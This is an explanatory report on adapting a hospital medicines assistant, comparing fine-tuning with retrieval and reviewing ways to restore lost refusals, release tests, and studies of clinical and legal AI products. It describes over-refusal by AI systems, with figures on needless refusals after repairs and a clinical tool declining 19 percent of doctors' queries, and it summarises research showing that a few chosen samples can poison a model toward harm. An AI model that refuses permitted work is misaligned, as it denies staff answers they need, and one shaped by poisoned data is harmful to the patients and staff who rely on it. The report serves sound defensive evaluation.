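A single refusal rate can't show whether an adapted model has started answering requests that staff need answered or requests it should refuse. Suppose the unadapted model refuses 300 test requests, and pharmacists decide that staff need answers to 60 of them and that the other 240 should stay refused. An adapted model that refuses 240 of the 300 has a refusal rate of 80 percent, whether it answers the 60 that staff need or 60 that it should refuse. The hospital should apply its 2-point limit only to the 240 that should stay refused, and move the other 60 to the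 domain test, where a refusal counts as an error. Pharmacists should sort the requests before training, because afterwards it will be tempting to dismiss every lost refusal as unnecessary.

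## Fine-tuning with less loss: training choices and repairs

A hospital that decides to fine-tune can limit the damage when it prepares the data, during training, after training by editing the weights, and while the model writes its answers. Several of these measures restore refusals of harmful requests partly by making the model refuse harmless questions too, so the hospital has to check both kinds of refusal when it judges each measure. Suppose the hospital wants the medicines assistant to convert doses per kilogram into millilitres of syrup. Most of the 15 questions that the model got right only with example answers required this skill.

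### Cleaner data and shorter training

Choosing the examples carefully is the easiest protection. Removing wrong answers is essential but may not be enough. *GradShield* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 unusual samples from harmless datasets pushed a model towards harmful behaviour. The researchers chose those samples deliberately, so a random hundred should be less dangerous, but a filter for harmful content would probably miss the chosen ones. Having the model draft answers for pharmacists to correct also helps, because it keeps the training text close to what the model would have written anyway.

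Shorter training often lowers accuracy only slightly. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned dozens of versions of a small Qwen model with different settings. When they trained on example answers about chemistry or software tools, versions with modest gains kept some of their earlier abilities, while versions that approached the highest scores lost them rapidly. In mathematics, even small gains came with large losses of earlier abilities. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found that ordinary fine-tuning usually gained nothing after a single pass through the data. The hospital could therefore start with one pass at a low learning rate, save copies along the way, and use the earliest copy that meets its domain limits.

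Using LoRA doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. In an *RL's Razor* experiment with a small image classifier, the size of the weight change explained only 34 to 58 percent of the variation in forgetting, depending on the measure. Paramkusham's models also refused less often after fine-tuning with LoRA.

### Mixing in general and safety examples

Data mixing adds examples of the behaviour to be kept to the domain examples:

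total loss = domain loss + λ × loss on the examples to keep

The second term favors preserving refusals, and λ sets its weight. In a hypothetical mix, the hospital might add 600 general instructions and 300 refused requests to 3,000 dose conversions. Training would take about 30% longer if the examples were of similar length.

The added examples have to show the right behaviour, which Paramkusham's mostly helpful safety dialogues did not. The unadapted model is a safer source. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) records that model's refusals of harmful requests and pairs each request with a harmless version. For example, "How do I take opioids without leaving a trace?" might be paired with "How does the ward record the opioids it uses?"

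During training, the developers can then track how likely the recorded refusal is after the harmful request and after the harmless one. A drop after the harmful request means safety is weakening, and a rise after the harmless one means the model is growing too cautious. The method finds refusals by keyword, so someone should remove any abstentions before the hospital trains on them.

### A penalty for departing from the original model

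When a model learns from rewards, developers can subtract a penalty for moving away from the original:

objective = reward − β × KL(new ‖ original)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(new ‖ original) = Σ new(answer) × ln(new(answer) / original(answer))

The sum runs over the possible answers, and an answer that the new model never gives adds nothing. Suppose there are only three possible answers to a conversion question, with invented probabilities:

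| | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, in a full sentence | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Right, as a bare number and unit | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward (1 if right) | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Divergence from the original | 0 | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| Objective with β = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

Models A and B are both always right, but A has kept the original's preference for full sentences while B has changed its style, so A scores higher after the penalty. If β were 1, however, A would score only 0.49 and the original would score higher. Too large a penalty therefore stops the model from learning. The penalty also requires more computation, because the developers have to run the original model alongside the new one.

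### Learning from the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning can preserve earlier abilities even without this penalty. In *RL's Razor*, models trained with right-or-wrong rewards kept nearly the same scores on earlier tasks, while models trained to imitate example answers reached similar scores on the new tasks but got substantially worse at the earlier ones.

To find out why, the researchers compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. How much the model forgot depended on whose answers it learned from. It forgot little with the two methods that used its own answers, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers. It forgot more with the two that used answers from elsewhere, including one in which it learned from wrong answers as well as right ones.

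A model already assigns a fair probability to its own answers, so training on the right ones tends to produce something like model A. Training on somebody else's answers can pull it towards model B. Divergence on the new task explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in the image classifier and 71 percent in the language models. The researchers calculated divergence by averaging over the original model's answers, the reverse of the formula above. The formula's version explained nearly as much of the variation for the classifier, at 93 percent.

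Imitation can also limit forgetting if the examples are close enough to what the original model would produce. For the classifier, the researchers calculated which set of correct labels was closest to its original predictions. Ordinary supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

The hospital could use a simple version of this, in which the model answers each conversion question several times, software checks the arithmetic, and the team fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers. One weakness of the evidence is that the forgetting tests covered knowledge, common sense, coding and following instructions, but not refusals. But Fraser and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers did far less damage to safety, which suggests that the benefit extends to refusals.

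### Self-distillation

The model may rarely get a conversion right without examples, which leaves few correct answers to train on. Self-distillation deals with this by using two copies of the same model, a teacher that sees an example answer and a student that does not. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues' method works like this:

1. The student receives a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher receives the question and an expert's example answer, and computes how probable each token of the student's answer would be.
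3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, and the process repeats.

On a test of choosing software tools, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights succeeded 42 percent of the time on its own and 100 percent of the time when given the matching example. Its divergence from the original model was 0.68 with the example, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples in the usual way.

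They also trained Olmo 3 7B, a reasoning model, on medical answers that came without any reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 percent and made its responses 29 percent shorter. Self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7 percent and shortened its responses by only 9 percent, but it required about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time of ordinary fine-tuning.

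Self-distillation fails when the model is too small to learn well from an example in its input. On chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 7-billion-parameter model did 4 points better and a 14-billion-parameter model did 7 points better. Student models also sometimes used phrases picked up from the teacher, such as "Based on the text...", when they had been given no text. A medicines assistant that did this would refer a nurse to a source that wasn't there.

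A hospital buying this as a service should ask which version it is getting. *iSDFT* (2026) notes that an older method with the same name generates all its training answers in advance. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that models learned the new skill less well when trained on a fixed set of teacher-written answers.

Later results on repeated training are less encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reported that a related method, SDPO, balanced new coding skill and earlier abilities better than GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in sequence. SDPO at first scored 56.4 percent in mathematics, against GRPO's 44.7, but by the end of the sequence its score had fallen to 34.4 percent. Its final tool-use score was 9.9 percent, compared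 with 48.9 before any training. GRPO finished above the original model in every category. When the SDPO teacher followed the student more quickly, the model's scores collapsed after the third subject and stayed near zero.

SDPO's teacher learns from feedback instead of expert examples, so the result may not apply to every form of self-distillation. When Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained a model on three skills in sequence, it kept each skill as it learned the next. Still, a hospital that plans to retrain often should test the whole sequence, because a model that does well after the first round may do worse after later ones.

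Wang, Zhao and colleagues also found the largest losses on tasks moderately similar to the training task. Performance improved on very similar tasks and was unharmed on most of the distant ones. After training the model on syrup doses, the hospital should therefore test it on moderately similar tasks, such as calculating infusion rates.

### Training from a written policy

Self-distillation can also teach a model new refusals. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written safety policy and needs no expert answers. A strong model writes requests that would break the policy. For each request, the teacher answers with the policy in its input and the student answers without it. The method keeps the requests where the student most strongly prefers its own answer to the teacher's, because the policy changes the answer most for those requests. It then trains the student to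 match the teacher.

The results for Qwen2.5 7B, in percent, were:

| | Original | Policy in the prompt | Trained on example answers | PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, average of four tests | 31.5 | 19.3 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Harmless but alarming-sounding requests answered | 94.4 | 85.2 | 81.6 | 88.8 |
| Mathematics accuracy | 53.4 | 54.2 | 40.4 | 54.2 |

PolicyAlign reduced harmful answers slightly more than training on examples did, with fewer needless refusals and no loss in mathematics. It still refused more harmless requests than the original model.

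The researchers also used PolicyAlign to train the same model separately for medicine, law and finance, and GPT-4o rated the harm in its answers from 1 to 5. The average rating fell from 1.75 to 1.10 on a medical test, from 3.94 to 2.08 on a legal test and from 4.29 to 2.21 on a financial test. PolicyAlign lowered accuracy on MedQA from 58.9 to 57.3 percent, whereas training on example answers lowered it to 46.0 percent. On a financial test, PolicyAlign left accuracy at 42.0 percent, while training on example answers lowered it to 35.3 percent.

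PolicyAlign also worked on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, reducing its average rate of harmful answers from 19.3 to 4.7 percent. So self-distillation can work on small models, perhaps because following a policy is easier for them than learning a skill from an example. All these tests used single messages, and none of the models had first lost refusals through domain training, so it is uncertain how well PolicyAlign would repair a model that had. It would suit a lasting rule, such as refusing to help anyone divert controlled drugs, but a maximum dose that may change next month should go in the input.

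### Moving the weights back

If a finished model has lost refusals, the simplest repair is to merge its weights with the original ones:

W = W_original + λ(W_tuned − W_original)

The merged model is the same as the fine-tuned model at λ = 1 and the original at λ = 0. With LoRA, merging means scaling down the added correction. This takes almost no time, so the team can try several values of λ. The team has to test each one, because lowering λ may remove the new skill before it restores the refusals.

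A more selective method, SafeMERGE, merges only some layers. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared it with another repair, SPECTRA, on five medical, legal and financial models. SafeMERGE increased needless refusals by 11 to 19 percentage points. An independent test would be useful, because the same researchers developed SPECTRA.

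SPECTRA adds back the original model's tendency to refuse without any further training:

1. Run harmful and harmless requests through the original model. Subtract the average internal state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The result, r, is a candidate "refusal direction". The researchers compute one for many layers and positions, and keep the one that best stops refusals when they remove it and causes them when they add it.
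2. Run harmful requests through the fine-tuned model and find the few directions that account for most of a layer's output. The matrix Π keeps only the part of an output that lies along those directions.
3. Change the layer's weights to W' = W + α r rᵀ Π W, where α sets the strength.

If the layer's output was h, it becomes

h + α(r · Πh)r

so the size of the push towards refusal depends on the request. With r scaled to length 1 and the invented value α = 0.5, a harmful request for which r · Πh is 6 gets a push of 3, while a dosing question for which it is 0.2 gets a push of 0.1.

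The table shows the results in percent. Domain accuracy is an average where there were two tests. The last column gives the change in needless refusals in percentage points.

| Fine-tuned model | Harmful domain requests answered | Domain accuracy | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8 → 11.6 | 59.6 → 59.6 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0 → 5.4 | 74.0 → 74.0 | +0.3 |
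| Llama 2, law | 17.0 → 6.5 | 46.8 → 46.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5 → 7.1 | 66.7 → 70.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8 → 7.0 | 68.0 → 66.7 | +1.3 |

These are good results for a repair that needs no training, but they probably understate needless refusals because they come from 1,000 ordinary instructions, few of which would sound dangerous. A nurse's question about a toxic dose of paracetamol would be a harder test. The financial Gemma model also lost 5 points on a general reading test, and three of the five models got worse at following instructions over several turns, though all the scores on that test were too low to prove much. Chhabra and colleagues tested only older models and had to tune the settings for each one.

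### Letting a small model guide the first words

Refusals depend heavily on how an answer begins, so another repair changes only the beginning. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call their method AlignBeam. A small general model that refuses reliably guides the specialist's first few tokens, usually six. At each position the method blends the two models' probabilities:

p = α × p(small model) + (1 − α) × p(specialist)

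Suppose the small model gives a first word that begins a refusal a probability of 0.95, and the specialist gives it 0.30. With α = 0.5, the blend gives it about 0.63, so a refusal becomes the more likely opening. The method prepares three openings, the specialist completes each one, and another small model picks the safest answer. The specialist and the small model it is blended with can come from different families, because the software translates tokens between their vocabularies.

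On a standard set of harmful requests, AlignBeam raised the refusal rate from 40.2 to 91.7 percent for a medical model and from 29.6 to 94.8 percent for a financial one. It helped much less with disguised requests, where the medical model's refusal rate rose from 14.1 to 16.2 percent.

Its main drawback is that it increases needless refusals. With Llama 3.1 8B, a general model without safety training, they rose from 5.6 to 40.0 percent on one set of harmless requests and from 11.0 to 22.3 percent on another. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the small model's own excessive caution. A hospital whose staff need frank answers about overdoses could not accept such a rise.

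The effect on domain accuracy is less clear. The medical model's score fell by only 0.4 points, but it started at 13.1 percent, so it had little room to fall. That test also used only one opening, while the safety tests used three. Using three openings takes about five times as long as running the specialist alone, and using one takes about twice as long.

Guiding a specialist model throughout its answer can greatly reduce its accuracy. When Gan and colleagues tested methods that use a general model as the guide, a mathematics model's accuracy fell from 79.0 to 27.7 percent with one guide but stayed around 76 percent with three others. Most of the wrong outputs under the worst guide contained the right answer, but the guide had caused the model to keep writing after it. A medicines assistant with that fault might give the right dose and then a different one. AlignBeam guides only the first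 few tokens, which should avoid most of this problem, but a hospital would still have to repeat its domain test whenever it changed the guide.

Gan and colleagues' alternative, CREST, adjusts the specialist model's internal state instead of its token probabilities. It takes only 1.3 times as long as running the specialist alone and caused no measurable loss of domain accuracy. The safety gains were modest. A mathematics model's rate of safe responses rose from 92 to 96 percent, and a medical model that already refused 99 percent of unsafe requests stayed at that rate.

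For the medicines assistant, the best starting point is to train on the model's own correct answers with some recorded refusals mixed in. If refusals still fall too far, SPECTRA is worth trying before AlignBeam because it adds no running time and seems to cause fewer needless refusals.

### Releasing the medicines assistant

None of these measures is dependable enough to replace testing. The hospital's release procedure could have four steps:

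1. **Candidate.** Train three versions with different random seeds, choose one using the diagnostic questions, and fix everything about it, including the weights, system prompt, search settings and any guide or guard. Fix the scorer too.
2. **Domain tests.** Run the 400 locked questions, the 300 questions on high-risk medicines, and a set of frank questions that staff legitimately ask. Pharmacists read every answer that has become wrong.
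3. **Regression tests.** Compare the candidate with the unadapted model on harmful requests, abstention, format and neighbouring skills. None of these cases may have appeared in the mixed training data or helped to set λ, α or the refusal direction.
4. **Decision.** The chief pharmacist compares the results with the written limits, then releases the candidate, sends it back for repair or abandons it.

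The separation in step 3 matters because a model can learn the test cases without learning the behaviour they are meant to test, as happened with the model that Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues fine-tuned.

Suppose the team tests the first candidate on 4,000 harmful requests. The candidate answers 130 that the unadapted model refused and refuses 10 that the unadapted model answered. That is a net loss of 120 refusals, or 3 percentage points, which exceeds the limit of 2. The team repairs the weights with SPECTRA. This creates a new candidate, so the team must rerun every test. It uses 4,000 new harmful requests, because if it kept adjusting and retesting on the old ones, some version would eventually pass by luck.

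The repaired candidate newly answers 50 requests and newly refuses 14. Its loss is 0.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.5 to 1.3, so it passes. But it refuses 22 of 200 frank questions from staff (11 percent), while the first candidate refused 6. Needless refusals count as wrong answers, so this rate is well above the limit of 4 percent.

The team could weaken the repair and try once more, but the training would correct the model's answers to at most 15 of the 400 diagnostic questions, and ordinary software can convert milligrams per kilogram into millilitres without error. If the next candidate also fails, the hospital should keep the unadapted model and give it a calculator for these conversions.

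## What direct comparisons found, and how the methods combine

Researchers who tried fine-tuning and retrieval on the same model disagree about which helps more. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in their test questions and in how well the documents covered them. Commercial products are harder to compare because they also differ in their underlying models, instructions and search tools.

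### Fine-tuning and retrieval on the same model

Early results favoured retrieval for supplying facts. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), asked small models multiple-choice questions about events that happened after their training. Mistral 7B answered 48 percent correctly unaided, 50 percent after continued pretraining on the relevant articles, 59 percent after training on several paraphrases of them, and 88 percent with retrieval. Balaguer, Benara and colleagues, in *RAG vs Fine-tuning* (2024), found that fine-tuning raised accuracy on questions about agriculture by about 6 percentage points, and that retrieval added about 5 more.

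*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested two models with 4 billion weights, each with and without retrieval, on 1,273 MedQA exam questions. The models were Gemma 3, a general model, and MedGemma, a medically trained model that Google built from Gemma 3. With retrieval, the models received up to three passages from explanations written for a different set of medical exam questions.

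| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% |

MedGemma was right on 231 questions that Gemma got wrong, and wrong on 144 that Gemma got right, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Retrieval had no statistically significant effect on either model. Adding the retrieved passages corrected 156 of Gemma's wrong answers but made 145 of its right answers wrong.

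Ha and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with larger versions of the same models. When the models wrote conclusions for meta-analyses without documents, MedGemma 27B scored 2.17 out of 5 and Gemma 27B scored 1.77, a significant difference. With exactly the right abstracts, they scored 2.72 and 2.58, and the difference was no longer significant. Both models gained more from the abstracts than MedGemma had gained from medical training.

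The two methods can supply some of the same information, in which case their gains overlap:

overlap = gain from training without documents − gain from training with documents

The overlap was roughly zero in Balaguer and colleagues' study. In Ha and colleagues' study, it was 0.26 (0.40 − 0.14), or about two-thirds of the gain from medical training. The remaining 0.14 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), so medical training may still have helped a little. With five abstracts from a real search for each sub-question, MedGemma's lead was 0.31, which suggests that training helps more when the search misses relevant information.

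The type of question probably explains much of the disagreement. A typical exam question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis or the next step, which takes reasoning that no single passage supplies. Varshney and Yadav's medical results fit this explanation. Retrieval raised their 4-billion-weight model's accuracy by 0.9 points on MedQA's exam questions, the same gain Buskila measured for Gemma. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from research abstracts, retrieval raised accuracy from 31.0 to 68.2 percent, so small models can evidently use a passage when it contains the answer.

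The documents also fitted the questions much better in Ha and colleagues' study than in Buskila's. Ha and colleagues kept only meta-analyses whose conclusions an AI model judged to follow from the abstracts. That left 187 of 1,463 candidates, from which they chose 81. Buskila's passages covered medicine broadly, and the experiment had no oracle condition to measure performance with the right passage. Model size may also matter, since a larger model should be better at combining several passages, but neither study compared sizes of the same model.

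Most questions to the medicines assistant can be answered by applying a rule, so they are closer to Ha and colleagues' task than to a medical exam.

### Fine-tuning can stop a model from searching

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) made a broader comparison in Thai law, testing 33 models on 500 questions drawn from court decisions. Each model answered from memory, then with a tool for searching the law in force at the time, and then with the sections the court had relied on. AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai Bar Council's marking scheme.

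Nine of the models had received further training on Thai or legal text. The table shows how the scores of the five larger ones differed from those of the models they were built from.

| Further-trained model | From memory | With search | With the right sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | −0.17 | +0.63 | +0.59 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal | −0.05 | −0.58 | −0.86 |
| OpenThai 2.0 27B | −0.22 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
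| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | +0.51 | +0.83 | +0.82 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B | −0.01 | −0.35 | 0.00 |

Legal training did not improve either legal model's answers from memory, but it changed how often they searched. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal searched 16.1 times per question, up from 10.3, and also applied the right sections better when it received them. OpenThai 2.0 Legal stopped searching, although the model it was built from had searched 2.9 times per question. Because fine-tuning can change how a model already uses a search tool, a hospital that fine-tunes a search agent should count its searches before and after training.

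Searching made a much bigger difference than further training. It raised the score of Qwen3.8 27B, a general open-weight model, from 3.18 to 5.48, and 27 of the 33 models scored higher with search. The six that lost points either rarely searched or could not use what they found. Most of the models answered each question only once, and all used the same prompt, which may not have suited every model. Small differences in the table could therefore be noise.

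The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Fable 5.1, a frontier model from Anthropic, scored 7.40 from memory alone, while the best further-trained model scored 6.48 when given the right sections. This strongly supports using a general model in a field whose rules are public. The case is weaker for the medicines assistant, because no model can have memorised the hospital's rules. But Claude Fable 5.1 also scored highest when every model received the right sections, which is the condition closest to the hospital's.

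### Clinical products against general models

Medprompt had shown in 2023 that a well-prompted general model could beat medically tuned ones. In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of current products by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health in New York. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer clinicians' questions, with three general models. The tests were 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench questions and 100 queries that doctors had put to the hospital's own GPT service. Twelve physicians rated the answers to the doctors' queries from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site heise, reports these scores:

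| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Doctors' queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19 percent of the doctors' queries, compared with 1 to 3 percent for the general models. These refusals are a flaw if the system had the information to answer, but a hospital would want some of them if the information was missing.

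The study cannot show whether retrieval helped or hurt. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* notes that the makers of the clinical products have not published their architectures, underlying models or training. OpenEvidence might have excellent documents and a weaker model, or a strong model and poor search. Researchers would have to run the same model with and without OpenEvidence's documents to isolate the effect of retrieval. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* makes a similar point about fine-tuning. Most medical models in that comparison did no better than several general ones, but the models also differed in size and generation, so the result does not show that medical fine-tuning is ineffective.

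*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the study's peer reviewers had raised a serious concern that general models may have seen the answers to the public tests in training, so the researchers added the doctors' queries. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the study because the researchers had released only some of the queries. OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann stood by the study and said the researchers had disclosed their interests as the rules required.

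A second study soon found the reverse. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. Specialists in the relevant field compared pairs of answers without knowing which systems had written them. The three general models could search the web. For accuracy, each system's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of its comparisons, were:

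| System | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, verifiability and especially the quality of its sources. But the company ran the data collection, and only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. Length may explain part of GPT-5.5's poor result, because its answers were shorter in 83.4 percent of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer. The specialists took a median of about two minutes per comparison, too little time to check many claims against their sources.

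Each study took its real questions from one kind of system, and that kind of system did better in that study. Doctors may well ask ChatGPT and OpenEvidence different things, but that would not explain why the results also differed on questions from HealthBench. On those, the general models led clearly in the first study, while physicians preferred OpenEvidence in the second. The scoring could account for this, since the first study used AI judges and the second asked physicians to choose between two answers. The studies also tested different versions of some of the models. A hospital choosing between such products would learn more from testing them on 200 of its own questions than from either study.

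Neither result will stay current for long. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that in OpenEvidence's own test, its new Darwin model answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly, while three general models scored 99.1 to 99.7 percent. MedQA can no longer distinguish between such systems. OpenEvidence's new products for everyday use differ in how much they search. One answers in under five seconds, another searches for longer and takes about 30 seconds, and a third takes five minutes to write a report. A nurse could use the first at a bedside, but the third would be too slow.

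### Two ways to build a legal product

Two legal products from 2026 use different methods. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, trained its own model, Thomson, starting from an open-weight model. OpenAI built Astra for Law by adding legal settings, tools and a search index to GPT-6 Astra.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company started from Qwen3.5-397B and updated all of its weights through continued pretraining, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and earlier experiments. An organisation that budgets only for the training run would greatly underestimate the cost.

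In the company's tests, the original and trained models had the same tools wherever a test allowed any. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 |
| Harvey's tests of legal agents | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| Legal research with many searches | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| Following instructions | 85.6 | 91.4 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 |
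| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial safety tests | 95.9 | 93.4 |

Thomson Reuters (2026) argues in its launch announcement that training improves a model in ways that access to the right content does not. The results for legal agents support this, but the gain was small for research with many searches, where content matters most. Claude Opus 4.8, a general model, averaged 78.3 on the legal tests, almost the same as Thomson. The company mainly gained a model it controls and can run cheaply, rather than better legal answers than it could have bought.

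The report describes coding as the only area with mild forgetting, but its table also shows lower scores for factuality, robustness and adversarial safety. The average of the last three rows rose from 71.4 to 83.6 only because of a large improvement in political neutrality. Some of the losses may be noise, and robustness improved in the smaller version of Thomson. Still, a buyer who saw only the average would conclude that training had made the model safer in every area.

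The company also ran a blind study of more than 3,000 conversations, in which experts preferred Thomson to five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Thomson led clearly on legal questions, but the results on general questions were mixed. It had access to licensed legal databases and the Reuters news feed, while the other systems had the open web. The study fairly compares what customers could buy, but it does not separate the benefit of training from the benefit of the documents.

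OpenAI reports that Astra for Law scored 54 percent in the company's own evaluation, compared with 38.7 percent with web search alone. The 15.3-point gain came from the whole package, so it does not show how much the search index contributed. The result is also not comparable with Thomson's scores, because each company chose its own tests.

No independent comparison of the two products seems to exist yet. Thomson Reuters gave some academics early access, and its announcement quotes two of them. One asked Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude difficult corporate tax questions. All three answered correctly, and the tester preferred Thomson, partly for its links to legal treatises. The other found Thomson's citations generally competitive with those of leading models. These remarks are informal, and the company chose which ones to publish. Anyone doing non-commercial research can download the small version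 and test it.

In an older independent test, run by Vals AI in 2025, ChatGPT's sources were more authoritative than the legal products' only on questions that needed the latest information, which ChatGPT could find by searching the web. This supports paying for access to a good legal database, whichever model uses it.

### Training a model to use retrieved text

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to use search results. RAFT, which Zhang, Patil and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model on questions paired with several passages and an answer written by GPT-4. In most examples, one passage contains the answer and the others are distractors, while the remaining examples have only distractors.

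SimRAG, a later method, has the model write its own questions from the domain's documents. It keeps a question only if the search finds the passage that the question came from. This seems a sensible quality check, but the model then never trains on a failed search. TriageRAG, which Varshney and Yadav introduced in October 2026, keeps those failures and uses them:

1. Fine-tune the model on general examples of answering from passages and of writing questions.
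2. Have it write questions and answers from the domain's documents. Keep those it can answer when it sees the source passage.
3. Ask it each question four times without passages and four times with the five passages that the search returns.
4. Sort the questions by what went wrong, as in the table below. "Right" here means right at least three times out of four.
5. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on a mixture of all four groups, plus some general examples.
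6. Repeat from step 3 with the new model, because its weaknesses will have changed.

| Group | What happened | Intended share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Right without passages | 5% |
| Solved | Right only with passages, and the search found the evidence | 15% |
| Context failure | The search found the evidence, but the model was not reliably right | 60% |
| Retrieval failure | The search missed the evidence, and the model did not know the answer | 20% |

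The process resembles the hospital's diagnosis, except that the model writes the questions and no pharmacist marks the answers. For retrieval failures, the training input contains the unhelpful passages and the target is the correct answer, so the model learns that passages can be useless. There were too few context failures to fill their share of the training data, so solved questions filled most of the gap.

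Varshney and Yadav compared the methods using the same 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model and the same number of training examples per round. The table shows average accuracy after one round.

| Method | Medicine | Science | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages, no training | 52.3% | 87.4% | 68.0% |
| Retrieval only | 61.7% | 85.3% | 63.6% |
| SimRAG | 63.7% | 85.7% | 61.8% |
| Questions chosen at random | 64.2% | 87.5% | 67.6% |
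| TriageRAG | 64.8% | 87.6% | 68.2% |
| TriageRAG, with the evidence always supplied | 63.7% | 84.3% | 61.9% |

Supplying the missing evidence in the training examples removed TriageRAG's advantage over SimRAG. A model that always finds the answer in its training passages apparently learns to rely on any passage. The sorting contributed little, since TriageRAG beat random selection by only 0.1 to 0.7 points, although the difference on computer science was 2.3 points with a model twice the size. A mixture modelled on RAFT, in which a fifth of the examples contained only distractors, also came close to TriageRAG in the two fields where the researchers tried it.

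In science and computer science, all this training did little more than undo the harm from retrieval, so it would have been simpler to skip retrieval for those questions. In medicine, retrieval alone added 9.3 points, and all the later steps together added another 3.2.

Training the search model on its own failures lowered medical accuracy from 64.8 to 59.1 percent, probably because many of the generated questions did not point clearly to a single passage. If the hospital's search misses rules, adding a fixed second search or improving the headings should be safer than retraining the search model.

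TriageRAG's training goal is also wrong for the medicines assistant, because it teaches the model to answer from memory when the retrieved passages do not help. For those cases, the hospital would have to replace the target answers in the training data with abstentions, which Varshney and Yadav did not test.

### Choosing for the medicines assistant

The table starts from the hospital's diagnosis and adds some needs that the other tests or the hospital's circumstances could reveal. The question counts in the diagnosis are invented.

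| Diagnosed need | Method or combination | In the medicines assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Local facts that change (150 questions) | The documents in the prompt, or retrieval | Put the whole rulebook in the input while it is short enough, and search once the ward protocols make it too long |
| Exceptions in other chapters | Retrieval with a fixed second search, and software checks | Block an opioid answer for a patient with poor kidney function unless rule 31.4 is in the input |
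| The right form (35 questions) | System prompt | Require the unit, interval, maximum and rule number |
| Abstaining when no rule applies (27 questions) | Instructions and examples, then a separate check that the passages are sufficient | Fine-tune on unhelpful passages only if both measures fail |
| A routine skill (15 questions) | Examples in the prompt, or ordinary software | Use a calculator to convert doses into millilitres |
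| Wrong even with the rule and examples (20 questions) | A stronger general model with the same input | Repeat the domain and regression tests before switching |
| Refusals that weaken when the model receives documents | A clearer instruction, a guard model or a different model | Test harmful requests with the real rulebook in the input |
| A small model on the hospital's own machines | A medically trained model with retrieval | Compare MedGemma with Gemma, giving both the rules |
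| High-volume work in a stable format | A fine-tuned small model | Use it to sort incident reports, separately from the assistant |

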